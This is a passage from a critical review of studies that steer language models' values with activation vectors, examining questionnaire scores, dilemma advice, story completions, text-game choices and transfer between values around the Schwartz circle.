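Weak steering raises the expected rating by 0.50 but leaves the most likely answer at 3. Stronger steering raises the expected rating by only another 0.20 but changes the most likely answer to 4. The expected rating therefore shows small shifts that the most likely answer can hide or exaggerate. Averaging over many items smooths out some of the jumps in the most likely answer.

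Expected ratings also have a weakness, because Yu and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the five ratings to sum to 1 and ignore everything else the model might write. If a model would begin a refusal 95 percent of the time, its score comes entirely from the other 5 percent.

### PVQ scores under steering

Han and colleagues steered three instruction-tuned models with their two vectors for each of the ten values, one from ordinary responses and one from prompted responses. The table shows the average change in the target value's score on the six-point scale. The vectors come from English text, and the columns for other languages show results from translations of the questionnaire.

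| Model and strength | Vector | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 | Ordinary | +1.86 | +1.37 | +2.13 | +2.05 | +1.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 | Prompted | +2.44 | +1.49 | +2.71 | +2.46 | +1.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2 | Ordinary | +1.22 | +1.20 | +1.14 | +1.52 | +0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2 | Prompted | +1.73 | +1.36 | +1.35 | +2.12 | +0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 | Ordinary | +1.54 | −0.29 | +0.91 | +1.91 | −0.59 |
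| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 | Prompted | +1.02 | −1.71 | +1.33 | +1.81 | −1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2 | Ordinary | +0.80 | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.04 | −1.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2 | Prompted | +0.65 | −0.50 | −0.10 | +0.66 | −1.59 |

The effects in Qwen2.5-7B are large, with a gain of 2.44 points covering almost half of the 1-to-6 scale. At a slightly higher strength of 5, the average score rose from 2.92, below the midpoint, to 5.35 with the ordinary vectors and 5.76 with the prompted ones. These scores mean that the steered model's endorsement of portraits of the target value was close to the maximum. The gains in other languages suggest that the vectors encode more than English vocabulary.

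These scores, however, are raw rather than centred. If a vector raised the scores for all ten values from 2.92 to 5.35, Han and colleagues' measure would show a gain of 2.43 points, even though the model's priorities would be unchanged. The measure also lacks the comparison that Moore and colleagues made. Researchers could make that comparison for vectors by applying each of the ten separately to the same item and checking whether the matching vector has the largest effect.

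The effect was much smaller in free text. Han and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer the 40-item PVQ in its own words, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 10. In English, scores rose by 1.03 points with the ordinary vectors and 1.12 with the prompted ones. These gains are about 10 percent of the scale, compared with 37 and 49 percent on the rating version. In the four other languages, the gains ranged from 0.78 to 1.27 points. The prompted vectors lost most of their advantage in English and did slightly worse than the ordinary ones in Chinese and Korean. Much of the effect on ratings may therefore reflect how the model uses a rating scale, although the two scales and scoring methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

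The results for the other two models support this suspicion. Han and colleagues report that the effect grows linearly with strength, but in Llama-3.1-8B, doubling the strength of the prompted vectors reduced the English gain and turned the Chinese gain of 1.36 into a loss of 1.71. The free-text scores did not reverse, and in Chinese they rose slightly, from +0.41 to +0.52. The stronger vectors probably disrupted the model's use of the rating scale without weakening the targeted values.

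The smallest model has the same problem in Korean. At a strength of 2, both vectors lowered the score by 1.6 points. Han and colleagues also tried several variants of the vectors and amplified individual neurons, and all of these interventions lowered the Korean score by 1.4 to 1.6 points. Such different interventions are unlikely to have the same effect on ten values, so the drop looks like general damage to the model's ability to answer Korean rating questions.

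Han and colleagues attribute some of the variation between values to a ceiling, since a value that already scores high has little room to rise. Across several models, the starting score correlated at −0.66 with the gain from ordinary vectors and at −0.74 with the gain from prompted ones. A ceiling is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it because the gain is the steered score minus the starting score. If the steered scores were unrelated to the starting scores and equally spread out, the correlation would be −0.71 without any ceiling.

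The way researchers extract a vector also affects how well it steers. An earlier example showed why the weights of an accurate probe can make a poor steering vector, and Han and colleagues found this in practice. Their probes classified responses almost perfectly, but steering Qwen2.5-7B with the probe weights raised PVQ scores by 1.7 to 1.9 points, compared with 2.4 to 2.8 for the difference in means. Averaging activations over all the tokens of a response worked best. When they used only the middle five tokens, the gains in Qwen2.5-7B shrank to 0.13 points for the ordinary vectors and 0.81 for the prompted ones, and Llama-3.1-8B's scores fell by 1.4 to 1.8 points.

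### Moral foundations scores and steering strength

Yu and colleagues asked how a model's MFQ-2 scores change as they gradually increase the steering strength. They needed a measure of strength that they could compare across 14 models, so they divided the length of the added vector, α, by the average length of the activations at the same layer, *r*:

ρ = α / *r*

They estimated *r* from 10,000 web documents. A ρ of 0.20 means adding a vector one fifth as long as the average activation.

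For each foundation and layer, the researchers steered at strengths ρ of −0.20, −0.10, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and fitted a straight line to the changes in the score. The slope *k* is the change per unit of ρ, so a slope of 1 means that steering at 0.20 raises the score by 0.20 points. The fairness score averages the equality and proportionality items.

In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, Yu and colleagues found a layer where the score rose almost linearly with steering strength (*R*² of at least 0.90). Positive strengths raised the score and negative ones lowered it. This rules out general damage to the model as a simple explanation, because such damage would tend to push the ratings the same way whatever the sign of the vector.

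The 68 successes include some very small effects. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the overall slope was 1.42, so the strongest steering raised a foundation's score by about 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Steering had a larger effect on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with a slope of 2.62, or an increase of about 0.52 points. The base version of Mistral, whose results are also counted among the 68, had a slope of 0.13, or an increase of less than 0.03 points. These effects are far smaller than those on the PVQ, but the two studies use different vectors, strengths and scoring methods, and Yu and colleagues change only one token's activation.

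Post-training affected steering the same way it affected the separation of Reddit posts. The slope rose from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B, but the Qwen base models had slopes two to four times as steep as those of their instruction-tuned versions. The two measures use the same vectors, so they aren't fully independent, but their agreement makes it less likely that the difference between families comes from the questionnaire alone.

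The slopes also differ between foundations within a model. The table shows them for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, here as the change in score per unit of α, with each foundation at its own best layer.

| Foundation | Change in score per unit of vector length |
|---|---|
| Care | 0.239 |
| Fairness | 0.191 |
| Sanctity | 0.187 |
| Loyalty | 0.081 |
| Authority | 0.041 |

A vector of length 1 raises the care score by about a quarter of a point but the authority score by only 0.04. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate from non-moral posts in the base models, so a direction can help recognize a foundation in text and still have little influence on answers about it.

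Yu and colleagues suggest that post-training has partly merged the signals for authority and loyalty with the direction for social conventions. But their method could produce the same result without a merger, because they subtract the activations for breaches of convention from those for each foundation. Disrespecting a leader resembles breaking a social rule more than hurting someone does, so the subtraction may remove more of the signal for authority than of the signal for care.

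### Steering with SAE features

Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the directions they built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, using four models and five foundations. In 17 of the 20 combinations, the SAE direction changed the MFQ-2 score more per unit of ρ than the original vector did. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the SAE directions also had a clear effect on authority and loyalty, where the original vectors had little effect.

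They conclude that the features play a functional role in how the model handles moral questions and that the original vector averages some of them out. The features' larger effects show that the original vector is not the most effective direction, but they are weaker evidence that the features represent moral concepts. None of the features was confidently labeled as being about loyalty, yet the ones used for loyalty still changed answers about it. The authority features in this model include some for job titles and organizational management, which might affect answers about authority just because the topics are related.

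The SAE directions had a stronger effect, but they also lowered the MMLU accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more. At a ρ of 0.20 in either direction, accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with at most 0.6 for the original vector. Vectors of equal length can therefore disturb a model by different amounts, and part of the stronger effect in this model may come from disturbing it more. This explanation doesn't apply to the other three models, where SAE steering lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

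### The cost in general knowledge

Yu and colleagues limited ρ to 0.20 because stronger steering began to damage some models. They measured the damage by testing 11 of the 14 models on 2,000 MMLU questions. Up to 0.20, steering with the original vectors lowered accuracy by at most 2.25 percentage points, and nine models lost less than one point. At 0.40, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B lost up to 5.20 points and the base version of Mistral-7B up to 4.65. Instruction-tuned models were more robust, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct never changed by more than 0.25 points. Han and colleagues allowed a larger drop, with a limit of five points.

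One MMLU result casts doubt on the scoring method. Without steering, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered only 26.45 percent of the questions correctly, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing, while its base version scored 76.25 percent. Assistant training is very unlikely to have erased that much knowledge. More probably, this model doesn't give its answer in the first token, so the probabilities at that point are a poor guide to its answer. Yu and colleagues score the MFQ-2 the same way, and both failures among the 70 combinations, on care and authority, came from this model. These failures may therefore reflect the scoring method more than the directions, and the model's successes on the other three foundations are equally hard to interpret.

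MMLU is also a narrow test of side effects. A model's refusals, bias or toxicity could change while its factual knowledge stays intact, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure such changes comprehensively.

### Layers chosen on the same questionnaire

Both teams chose the steering layer using the same questionnaire on which they report results, and Han and colleagues also used PVQ scores to choose the steering strength. Choosing settings this way can greatly exaggerate the effect of steering. Suppose a vector truly raised the score by 1.0 at each of 28 layers, but quirks of the items made the measured gains vary independently around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The layer with the highest measured gain would then show a gain of about 1.6 on average.

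When Han and colleagues searched for the best layer for each vector, all 20 vectors in Llama-3.1-8B worked best at layers 11 to 14, and 19 of the 20 in Qwen2.5-7B worked best at layers 12 to 15. Chance would not produce such narrow ranges, so these two models probably do respond most strongly to steering in the middle of the network. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the selected layers range from 0 to 27, and the two self-direction vectors worked best at layers 3 and 27. The search in this model seems to have picked up a lot of noise, which would tend to inflate the measured gains, but the gains were still small.

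In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the selection of layers affects the main result. They considered only layers where the score rose in a nearly straight line, then took the steepest, so a combination counts as a success if a single layer passes. A nearly straight line is also easy to get, because most smooth responses look straight over a small enough range and the expected ratings contain no sampling noise. A vector unrelated to the foundation would probably also produce straight lines at many layers, with the score rising at some and falling at others. The 68 successes would be stronger evidence if random vectors of the same length rarely passed the same test.

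The *p*-values don't help with this. Each line is fitted to seven points, one of which is zero because the changes are measured from the unsteered score. Repeating the calculation would give the same points, so a low *p*-value shows that the points lie close to a straight line, not that the result would hold for a different prompt or set of items. A fairer test would choose the layer using half of the items and report the slope on the other half.

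The vectors don't come from the questionnaires, which limits how much tuning can explain. Han and colleagues also tested theirs on Value Portrait, a set of 284 items built from real user queries and model responses, in which the model rates how close each response is to its own thinking. The vectors for Qwen2.5-7B raised scores there too, although the researchers had chosen the settings on the PVQ. But Value Portrait also uses a six-point rating scale, so a general tendency to agree could raise these scores as well.

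## Steering and choices in dilemmas, advice and games

Steering can change what a model chooses as well as how it describes itself, at least in short tests on small models. The effect is clearest on choices that were already close, and some of the apparent changes may reflect a tendency to say yes or pick the first option. The tests range from rating other people's exchanges with chatbots, which is much like filling in a questionnaire, to acting in a text adventure game.

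### Ratings of real responses

Value Portrait is the test most like a questionnaire, because it asks a model to rate how close real replies are to its own thinking. The higher ratings that Han and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B suggest that the vectors affect how strongly it endorses everyday advice, but they don't show whether the vectors change the advice it gives. Researchers could rule out a general tendency to agree by asking the model to choose between two replies and varying their order.

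### Judgments and two-option choices

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether directions learned from abstract descriptions of a value also affect judgments and decisions about concrete situations. They used six open-weight Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The ten values they tested were patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. Some resemble Schwartz's values, but satiety and rest are closer to bodily needs.

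They extract a direction for each value in four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes 400 sentences about the value, each containing its name, and 400 sentences on unrelated subjects.
2. The model under study explains each sentence in up to 80 words.
3. GPT-4o scores every word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for how strongly it relates to the value.
4. At each layer, a linear probe learns to predict these scores from the activations. The probe's weights give the direction.

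For example, one explanation describes patriotism as more than blind loyalty to a nation. GPT-4o rated "patriotism" 6, "nation" 4 and "loyalty" 3. The probe therefore learns how relevant a word is to patriotism, whether or not the text presents patriotism favorably.

Zhang and colleagues first used the probes to detect values in three kinds of text: abstract explanations held out of training, descriptions of concrete events, and the models' own analyses of stories that involve a decision. In all six models, the probes generally scored texts about their own value higher than texts about the other values. This was true even for event descriptions that never name the value, such as one for curiosity in which children spend hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated how relevant the event descriptions were to each value, and their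 ratings agreed closely with the probes' scores.

The event descriptions are good evidence that the probes detect more than the value's name. The story analyses are less convincing, because the prompt included an instruction to analyze each story "only from the perspective of human-value". A model following this instruction would probably name the value, and the probes had learned from texts full of such names.

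Zhang and colleagues added a value's direction to the model's activations while it read a text, then recorded the probabilities of the possible answers. To test judgments, they asked whether the text was related to the value. To test decisions, they described a situation and asked the model to choose between two actions. In all six models, steering towards a value made the model more likely to call the text related to the value and to choose the action that expressed it, and steering away made both less likely.

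In one item, someone has promised to help a friend prepare for a job interview, but their manager asks them to stay for a client meeting that could lead to a promotion. Without steering, Llama-3-8B chose the meeting. When steered towards integrity, it chose to keep the promise. In another item, steering towards individualism made the model choose attending a concert alone over a planned hike with a friend.

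These results could partly reflect a shift towards certain answers regardless of their content. The instructions for writing the two-option items make the first option express the target value, so a vector that made the model choose option A more often would appear to strengthen that value. A vector that made the model answer "yes" more often would have the same effect on the relevance questions. Steering in the opposite direction doesn't rule this out, because subtracting such a vector would make the model choose option B or "no" more often.

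A third test gives some reason to suspect that steering biases models towards answering "yes". Zhang and colleagues showed the models exchanges from a public dataset and asked whether each reply was reasonable. In one, a user asks for details of how psychoactive compounds affect dopamine, and the reply is a refusal. Mistral-7B answered "unknown" without steering and "yes" when steered towards curiosity. If anything, curiosity should make the model less likely to approve of this refusal. In another exchange, steering towards patriotism made the same model approve of a refusal to praise the American invasion of Iraq. Two examples can't show how common this is, but a tendency to say "yes" explains them better than curiosity or patriotism does.

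Scoring answers by option letter can also misrecord the choice, because the letter may contradict the model's explanation. In an item about a free dessert after a large meal, option A was to accept and option B was to decline. Llama-3-8B answered "A" but described declining. When steered away from satiety, it answered "B" but argued for accepting.

Researchers could check for these problems by swapping the options, asking whether a text is *unrelated* to a value, and steering with the directions for other values.

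### Why abstract judgments did not change

Steering had no noticeable effect when the models judged whether abstract explanations were related to a value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may be stable in the model, while judgments about concrete cases can change.

But the tests weren't equally sensitive. GPT-4o wrote many of the event descriptions to be ambiguous, and the researchers removed those on which the unsteered model was already very confident. They didn't remove high-confidence items from the abstract test, where half the explanations concerned the value and half were unrelated to it. The models were nearly certain about most of that test's items.

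The same steering effect can look large on ambiguous items and nearly disappear on clear ones. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of "yes" by seven on every item. The probability of "yes" on an ambiguous item then rises from 50 to 87.5 percent. If the relevant items in the abstract test start at 99.9 percent and the irrelevant ones at 0.1 percent, they rise to about 99.99 and 0.7 percent, so the average rises only from 50 to 50.3 percent.

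Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that steering mainly affects intermediate cases. The results therefore don't show that the models represent abstract and concrete values differently. To test that, researchers could use equally ambiguous items at both levels or compare changes in odds instead of average probability.

Ambiguous items are sensitive to steering, so a large shift among items selected to be close calls doesn't imply that steering would often reverse a firm decision. Because the researchers scaled the vectors separately for each model, value and test, the results also don't show which values are easiest to steer.

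### Advice on dilemmas

Han and colleagues let models answer freely instead of choosing from a list. GPT-4o wrote 3,000 dilemmas about the ten Schwartz values, on 30 subjects such as parenting, money and politics. The researchers discarded 27 that weren't real dilemmas, didn't involve the intended value or contained serious errors, leaving 2,973.

The dilemmas are meant to set values against each other, but the instructions to GPT-4o specify only one value per dilemma. The dataset therefore can't systematically test, for instance, whether steering towards security makes a model sacrifice self-direction.

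Han and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare how strongly each steered answer and its unsteered counterpart expressed the target value. They chart how often the steered answer won, tied or lost for each value, and conclude that steering strengthens the target value in free answers as well as on the PVQ. They also ran the test in Chinese, Korean, French and Spanish. They had chosen the steering layers using the PVQ, so tuning on the dilemmas can't explain the results.

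A win doesn't necessarily mean that the advice changed. In one dilemma, Emily, a team leader, must decide whether to ask Jake, who has problems at home, to work overtime before a deadline. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B's answer was to talk to Jake privately, offer flexible hours, share out his work and perhaps extend the deadline. With a benevolence vector, its answer was that Emily should not ask Jake to work extra hours, followed by suggestions of flexible arrangements, counselling or time off, and a review of the workload. The steered answer is firmer, but the practical advice is much the same.

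Han and colleagues use this case to show that steering has little room to strengthen a value that the model already expresses. The case also shows why their measure can't distinguish a change of emphasis from a change of decision. Steering can change one without the other, as when Tlaie's steering changed a model's reasons but not its decision. Researchers could measure changes of decision by having a judge record the action each answer recommends, without knowing which answer was steered, and then counting how often the steered and unsteered answers recommend different actions.

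Another weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both judged the dilemma test and labelled the responses from which the researchers extracted the vectors. The vectors may therefore reflect how GPT-4o-mini labels each value, which could raise the steered answers' scores when the same model judges them. The printed prompt also places the unsteered answer first and the steered answer second. If the researchers used this order throughout, a bias toward the second answer would have increased the number of wins for steering.

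Three people checked GPT-4o-mini's judgments on 300 items and agreed with it 91.5 percent of the time. Agreement ranged from 85 percent for self-direction to 98 percent for universalism. However, they seem to have checked judgments of whether a single response expresses a value, which is easier than comparing two responses.

Han and colleagues repeated the comparisons with three other models as judges. Agreement among the judges was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44 for the vectors from ordinary responses and 0.43 for those from prompted responses. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The overall trends stayed the same, so the conclusion doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini alone, but the verdict on any one pair of answers is much less reliable than those trends.

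### Story completions

Hu and colleagues had a Llama-3.1 model continue the beginnings of stories and used GPT-5 to classify each continuation as virtuous, vicious or neutral. One story begins "When the elderly woman dropped her groceries". The unsteered model continued with a narrator too surprised to know what to do. Steering towards care produced an offer to carry the groceries to her car, while steering away from it produced a narrator who was too busy to help.

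The table shows the percentage of continuations that GPT-5 classified as virtuous or vicious at three steering strengths. The remainder were mostly neutral.

| Foundation | Virtuous at −2 | Virtuous at 0 | Virtuous at +2 | Vicious at −2 | Vicious at 0 | Vicious at +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20 | 65 | 92 | 67 | 14 | 1 |
| Sanctity | 17 | 65 | 90 | 68 | 14 | 2 |
| Authority | 17 | 55 | 87 | 73 | 11 | 3 |
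| Fairness | 14 | 36 | 76 | 59 | 15 | 7 |
| Loyalty | 17 | 58 | 61 | 64 | 10 | 2 |

In Hu and colleagues' detailed figures, more than 85 percent of continuations were virtuous at +2 for care, sanctity and authority, but only 76 percent for fairness and 61 percent for loyalty. At −2, the share was exactly 20 percent for care and lower for the other foundations. In their summary, they wrongly report more than 85 percent at +2 for all the foundations, and their figure of fewer than 20 percent at −2 is nearly right.

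They also say the effect increases steadily with strength, but loyalty peaked at 69 percent at a strength of +1 and then fell as neutral continuations became more common. A strength of 1 adds the full average difference in activations between virtuous and vicious sentences, and a strength of 2 adds twice that. The stronger loyalty vector may have pushed the activations outside the range where the model normally represents loyalty.

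Steering towards vice had a larger effect than steering towards virtue. On average, a strength of −2 raised the share of vicious continuations from 13 to 66 percent, while +2 raised the share of virtuous ones from 56 to 81 percent. The virtuous share had less room to rise because it was already higher without steering.

These effects are large, but the conditions were favourable. The vectors come from sentences with a neutral beginning and a virtuous or vicious ending, and in the test the model writes the same kind of ending. The beginnings also put almost no limits on how the story continues. A direction that easily makes such a story kinder might have much less influence when kindness means giving up something else.

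Some of the changes look more like changes in mood than in morality. After a visit to a historic temple, the narrator was "disgusted by its stench" with negative steering and "struck by its serene atmosphere" with positive steering. The vectors come from mostly pleasant and mostly unpleasant sentences, so they could produce this difference without representing sanctity.

The fairness examples raise a similar problem. With negative steering, a narrator was angry that a partner hadn't done their share of a group project. Hu and colleagues present this as resentment, a vice, but such anger can also show a concern for fairness. They report no human check of GPT-5's classifications, so it is unclear how often people would disagree with GPT-5.

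Their results also don't show that each vector affects its own foundation more than the others, since a vector that made every story nicer would produce much the same table.

Even a reliable change in these stories would only be a change in what a character does. Writing about someone who ignores an injured person is different from advising a user to ignore one, although both require the model to predict plausible text about people's behaviour.

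### Actions in a text game

The strongest evidence that steering changes choices comes from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games that Pan and colleagues published in 2023. The player reads each scene and picks one of several actions. Researchers use labels on the scenes to measure how much power the player seeks and how often it violates moral norms, for example by deceiving or injuring someone.

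Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its power and benevolence vectors while it played. The table shows the relative change in each score from the unsteered model.

| Vector | Power-seeking | Moral violations |
|---|---|---|
| Power, from prompted responses | +11.3% | +12.3% |
| Power, from ordinary responses | +6.6% | +9.0% |
| Benevolence, from prompted responses | −3.1% | −7.5% |
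| Benevolence, from ordinary responses | −3.2% | −9.8% |

These are relative changes, so an increase of 11.3 percent would raise a score of 100 to 111.3. The effects are modest, but they go in the direction expected from the values. The test also avoids some problems with the others. The model chooses actions instead of rating statements, so a tendency to use the top of a scale can't explain the results. The scores come from the game's labels, so they don't depend on a judge comparing the style of two answers.

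General damage to the model is also an unlikely explanation, since the power vectors raised both scores and the benevolence vectors lowered them.

The vectors seem to affect moral conduct in general at least as much as they affect power-seeking. All four changed violations more than power-seeking, and the benevolence vectors changed violations two to three times as much. This makes sense for benevolence, since someone who cares about others should avoid hurting them. For power, the model may commit more violations because it seeks more power, or because the vector also contains a general disregard for other people.

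Han and colleagues report no margins of error for these changes, and they tested only one model and two of the ten values. A decrease of 3 percent could be noise, especially if a few early choices send the model down a different branch of the story. Repeating the games with different random choices and with random vectors of the same length would show how large a change has to be to be meaningful. Testing achievement would also help, because it is next to power on the Schwartz circle but doesn't require control over others.

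### Self-descriptions and choices compared

Steering raised PVQ scores by up to about half the scale, although PVQ items are fairly abstract descriptions of what a person values. This result and the finding that steering leaves abstract judgments unchanged can both be correct, because on the PVQ the model rates how similar it is to a described person, while Zhang and colleagues ask it whether a text concerns a value. A model that becomes more patriotic should still recognize that an essay about patriotism is about patriotism.

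The starting points also differ. Before steering, Qwen2.5-7B's average PVQ score was near the middle of the scale, which left plenty of room for change, while the models' answers on the abstract texts were already almost certain.

The game scores and the PVQ rating scale have different units, so changes in choices are hard to compare with changes in questionnaire answers. The changes of 3 to 12 percent in the games look small beside the PVQ gains in the same model, which is consistent with self-descriptions being easier to steer than choices, but the figures don't show that they are.

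Steering is likely to change choices less than ratings, because a rating can rise with any increase in a preference, while a choice changes only if the preference overtakes the alternative. Suppose a model favours keeping a promise over earning a bonus by 5 points on some internal scale, and steering adds 2 points to the bonus. The model may rate money as more important than before, but it will still keep the promise. If the original gap had been 1 point, it would have chosen the bonus.

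Prompted vectors did better than ordinary ones on the PVQ, but only partly so in the games. The prompted power vector had a larger effect than the ordinary one, but the two benevolence vectors reduced power-seeking by almost the same amount, and the ordinary benevolence vector reduced violations more. A higher questionnaire score therefore does not reliably predict which vector will change behaviour most.

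Han and colleagues could use their existing data to check more directly whether the values with the largest PVQ gains also have the highest win rates on the dilemmas. With ten values in one model, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual threshold, so repeating the comparison across models would help. The dilemma test would also need to record whether the recommended action changes, because stronger wording about a value is itself a kind of self-description.

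### Tools, long tasks and larger models

These three studies don't cover the settings where a change in a model's values would matter most. None of them tests a steered model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and the models' choices have no effect outside the test. The games come closest to an extended task because earlier actions affect later scenes, but the player still picks from a short list of prepared actions.

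Results from single answers may not carry over to long tasks. A steered model that works for hours reads its own earlier plans and actions, so a small initial change could grow as later steps build on it. The model could also correct an action that doesn't fit the user's request. A test would have to follow the whole task and record the model's actions, including whether it reversed earlier choices.

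Steering's side effects would also matter more in long tasks. If a model gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time, it has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If steering lowers the rate to 98 percent, the chance drops to 13 percent. A one-point loss in accuracy that looks harmless on a multiple-choice test could therefore make an agent much less useful, and researchers could mistake its failures for changes in its values.

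The models in these tests of choices are also small, with at most 9 billion parameters. Han and colleagues steered the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on the PVQ, and prompted vectors raised its English score by 1.17 points, about half the gain in the 7-billion-parameter version. This difference is a reason not to assume that effects on choices stay the same as models grow, though one comparison doesn't establish a trend. Testing frontier models whose weights are private would require the developers' cooperation, because outside researchers can't add vectors to them.

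## Effects of steering one value on the others

If a model's values are related the way the Schwartz circle describes, steering towards benevolence should also strengthen universalism, its neighbour, and weaken power and achievement on the opposite side. In the best test of this, Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each of 20 values and measured the effect on all the others. Activation-difference methods produced roughly the predicted pattern, while output-optimized methods did not. Overlap between the values in the test questions could explain part of the pattern. The evidence from moral foundations is weaker.

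### The transfer test

Abootorabi and colleagues steer a model towards one value, then ask it held-out questions about another. Each question offers a value-aligned answer and a contrasting one, and the researchers record how much more often the steered model picks the aligned answer. Repeating this for every pair gives a 20 by 20 table. The diagonal shows the effect on the target value, and the other 380 entries show the effect of steering towards one value on another.

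The raw entries are hard to interpret because some vectors strongly affect every value, and answers to the questions for some values shift easily with any vector. The researchers therefore remove the row and column averages. The table below is an invented example with three values, and its entries are changes in percentage points.

| Steered towards | Benevolence questions | Universalism questions | Power questions | Row average |
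|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +12 | +9 | +6 | +9 |
| Universalism | +9 | +8 | +4 | +7 |
| Power | +3 | +1 | +11 | +5 |
| Column average | +8 | +6 | +7 | +7 |

The part of an entry that belongs to the particular pair, called the residual, is

residual = entry − row average − column average + overall average

Subtracting the row and column averages removes the overall average twice, so it is added back once. The residual for benevolence steering on universalism questions is 9 − 9 − 6 + 7 = +1, and on power questions it is 6 − 9 − 7 + 7 = −3.

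In this example, steering towards benevolence made the model choose the power-aligned answer 6 points more often, but the residual is negative because power gained less than the averages would predict. Residuals therefore can't show whether steering lowered the opposing values, though Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that good steering vectors suppress them.

The researchers then check the residuals against the circle:

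*F* = (1/380) Σ *R*(*A*, *B*) × cos(18° × *k*)

Here *R*(*A*, *B*) is the residual for steering towards *A* and testing *B*, and *k* is the number of steps between the two values on the circle. The cosine is the pair's expected similarity if the values are evenly spaced on the circle. So a residual of +1 for a neighbour adds 0.95 to the sum, and a residual of −3 for an opposite value adds 3.

*F* grows with both the size of the effects and their fit to the circle. To separate the two, the researchers also average the residuals at each of the ten possible distances and use a rank correlation to measure how consistently the averages fall as distance grows. This distance score is 1 if every extra step lowers the average. They use a third measure, which ignores exact positions, to test whether transfer is highest within a family of values, such as the two kinds of benevolence, and lowest between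 opposing higher-order groups.

### Results for the two types of method

On Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the four activation-difference methods had distance scores from 0.33 to 0.83, and the three output-optimized methods had scores from 0.08 to 0.20. On Llama-3.1-8B, the activation-difference methods scored from 0.43 to 0.99, and the output-optimized methods scored below zero. The other two measures also separated the two types of method, with the output-optimized methods scoring near zero.

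A rank correlation over ten averages has to exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the usual threshold. ODESteer's score of 0.33 on Qwen is therefore hard to distinguish from BiPO's 0.20, or from zero. Abootorabi and colleagues interpret the negative scores on Llama as systematic transfer to opposing values, but noise could also produce a negative score.

The top score on Llama, 0.99, is the best sign so far that the values form a circle and not just four clusters. By a rough calculation, four clusters arranged at random would average a distance score of 0.88 and reach 0.99 only about 4 percent of the time. The top score on Qwen, 0.83, is no higher than clusters alone would produce.

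Abootorabi and colleagues say that output-optimized methods steer the target value about as well as the other methods. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each method made the model choose the answer aligned with that value.

| Method | Type | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Activation-difference | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Difference in means (CAA) | Activation-difference | 11.7 | 17.6 |
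| SphericalSteer | Activation-difference | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | Activation-difference | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| OPT | Output-optimized | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| BiPO | Output-optimized | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| COLD-Steer | Output-optimized | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The claim holds on Qwen, except for COLD-Steer, but not on Llama. On Llama, SAS, CAA and SphericalSteer gained more than twice as much as any output-optimized method. Weak steering might therefore explain why the output-optimized methods show no pattern there, but ODESteer is evidence against this. Its gain on Llama was as small as theirs, yet its distance score was at least 0.43, while theirs were negative.

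The researchers also describe the effects of output-optimized methods on other values as unpredictable, but these effects could instead be uniform. If a vector made the model choose the aligned answer more often by about the same amount for every value, subtracting the averages would leave residuals near zero. The table of raw changes would show which description is right.

### Questions that express several values

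Shared labels may inflate the match between vectors, and they could also affect this test, because its questions come from the same arguments. If a universalism question also expresses benevolence, steering towards benevolence would raise the universalism score even if the model kept the two values entirely separate. This overlap would produce transfer that weakens with distance around the circle, the same pattern that Schwartz's theory predicts.

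Abootorabi and colleagues repeated their comparison of vectors on a sample with more single-label arguments, but they did not check transfer this way. A transfer test that used only single-label questions would be more convincing.

The individual entries are also imprecise. Each value has about 20 test questions, so one changed answer moves an entry by about 5 points. Averaging hundreds of entries reduces this noise, but a single entry, such as the effect of steering towards humility on hedonism, isn't reliable.

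### Geometric fit as a predictor of transfer

The researchers argue that the arrangement of the vectors matters because it predicts how steering affects other values. To test this, they pooled the seven methods on both models, which gave 14 observations. A method's match with the circle had a rank correlation of 0.84 with *F*, compared with 0.78 for its gain on the target value alone, an advantage of only 0.06. The advantage was 0.18 on the measure based on families and groups, which ignores the size of the effects.

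Fourteen observations are too few to establish a difference of 0.06. The 95 percent confidence interval around 0.84 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.95, and several observations are related because CAA and SphericalSteer start from the same direction. The two predictors are also hard to separate because their rank correlation in the published figures is 0.82. The methods that match the circle best are mostly those that steer the target most strongly.

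Some link between geometry and transfer is also unavoidable. If the vectors for benevolence and universalism are nearly identical, adding the benevolence vector will raise universalism about as much as adding the universalism vector does. Transfer confirms that the differences between vectors affect the model's answers, but it isn't a separate test of whether the model organizes its values in a circle. Abootorabi and colleagues treat it as independent confirmation, though, because it measures answers and doesn't use the angles between vectors.

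### Causal graphs among values

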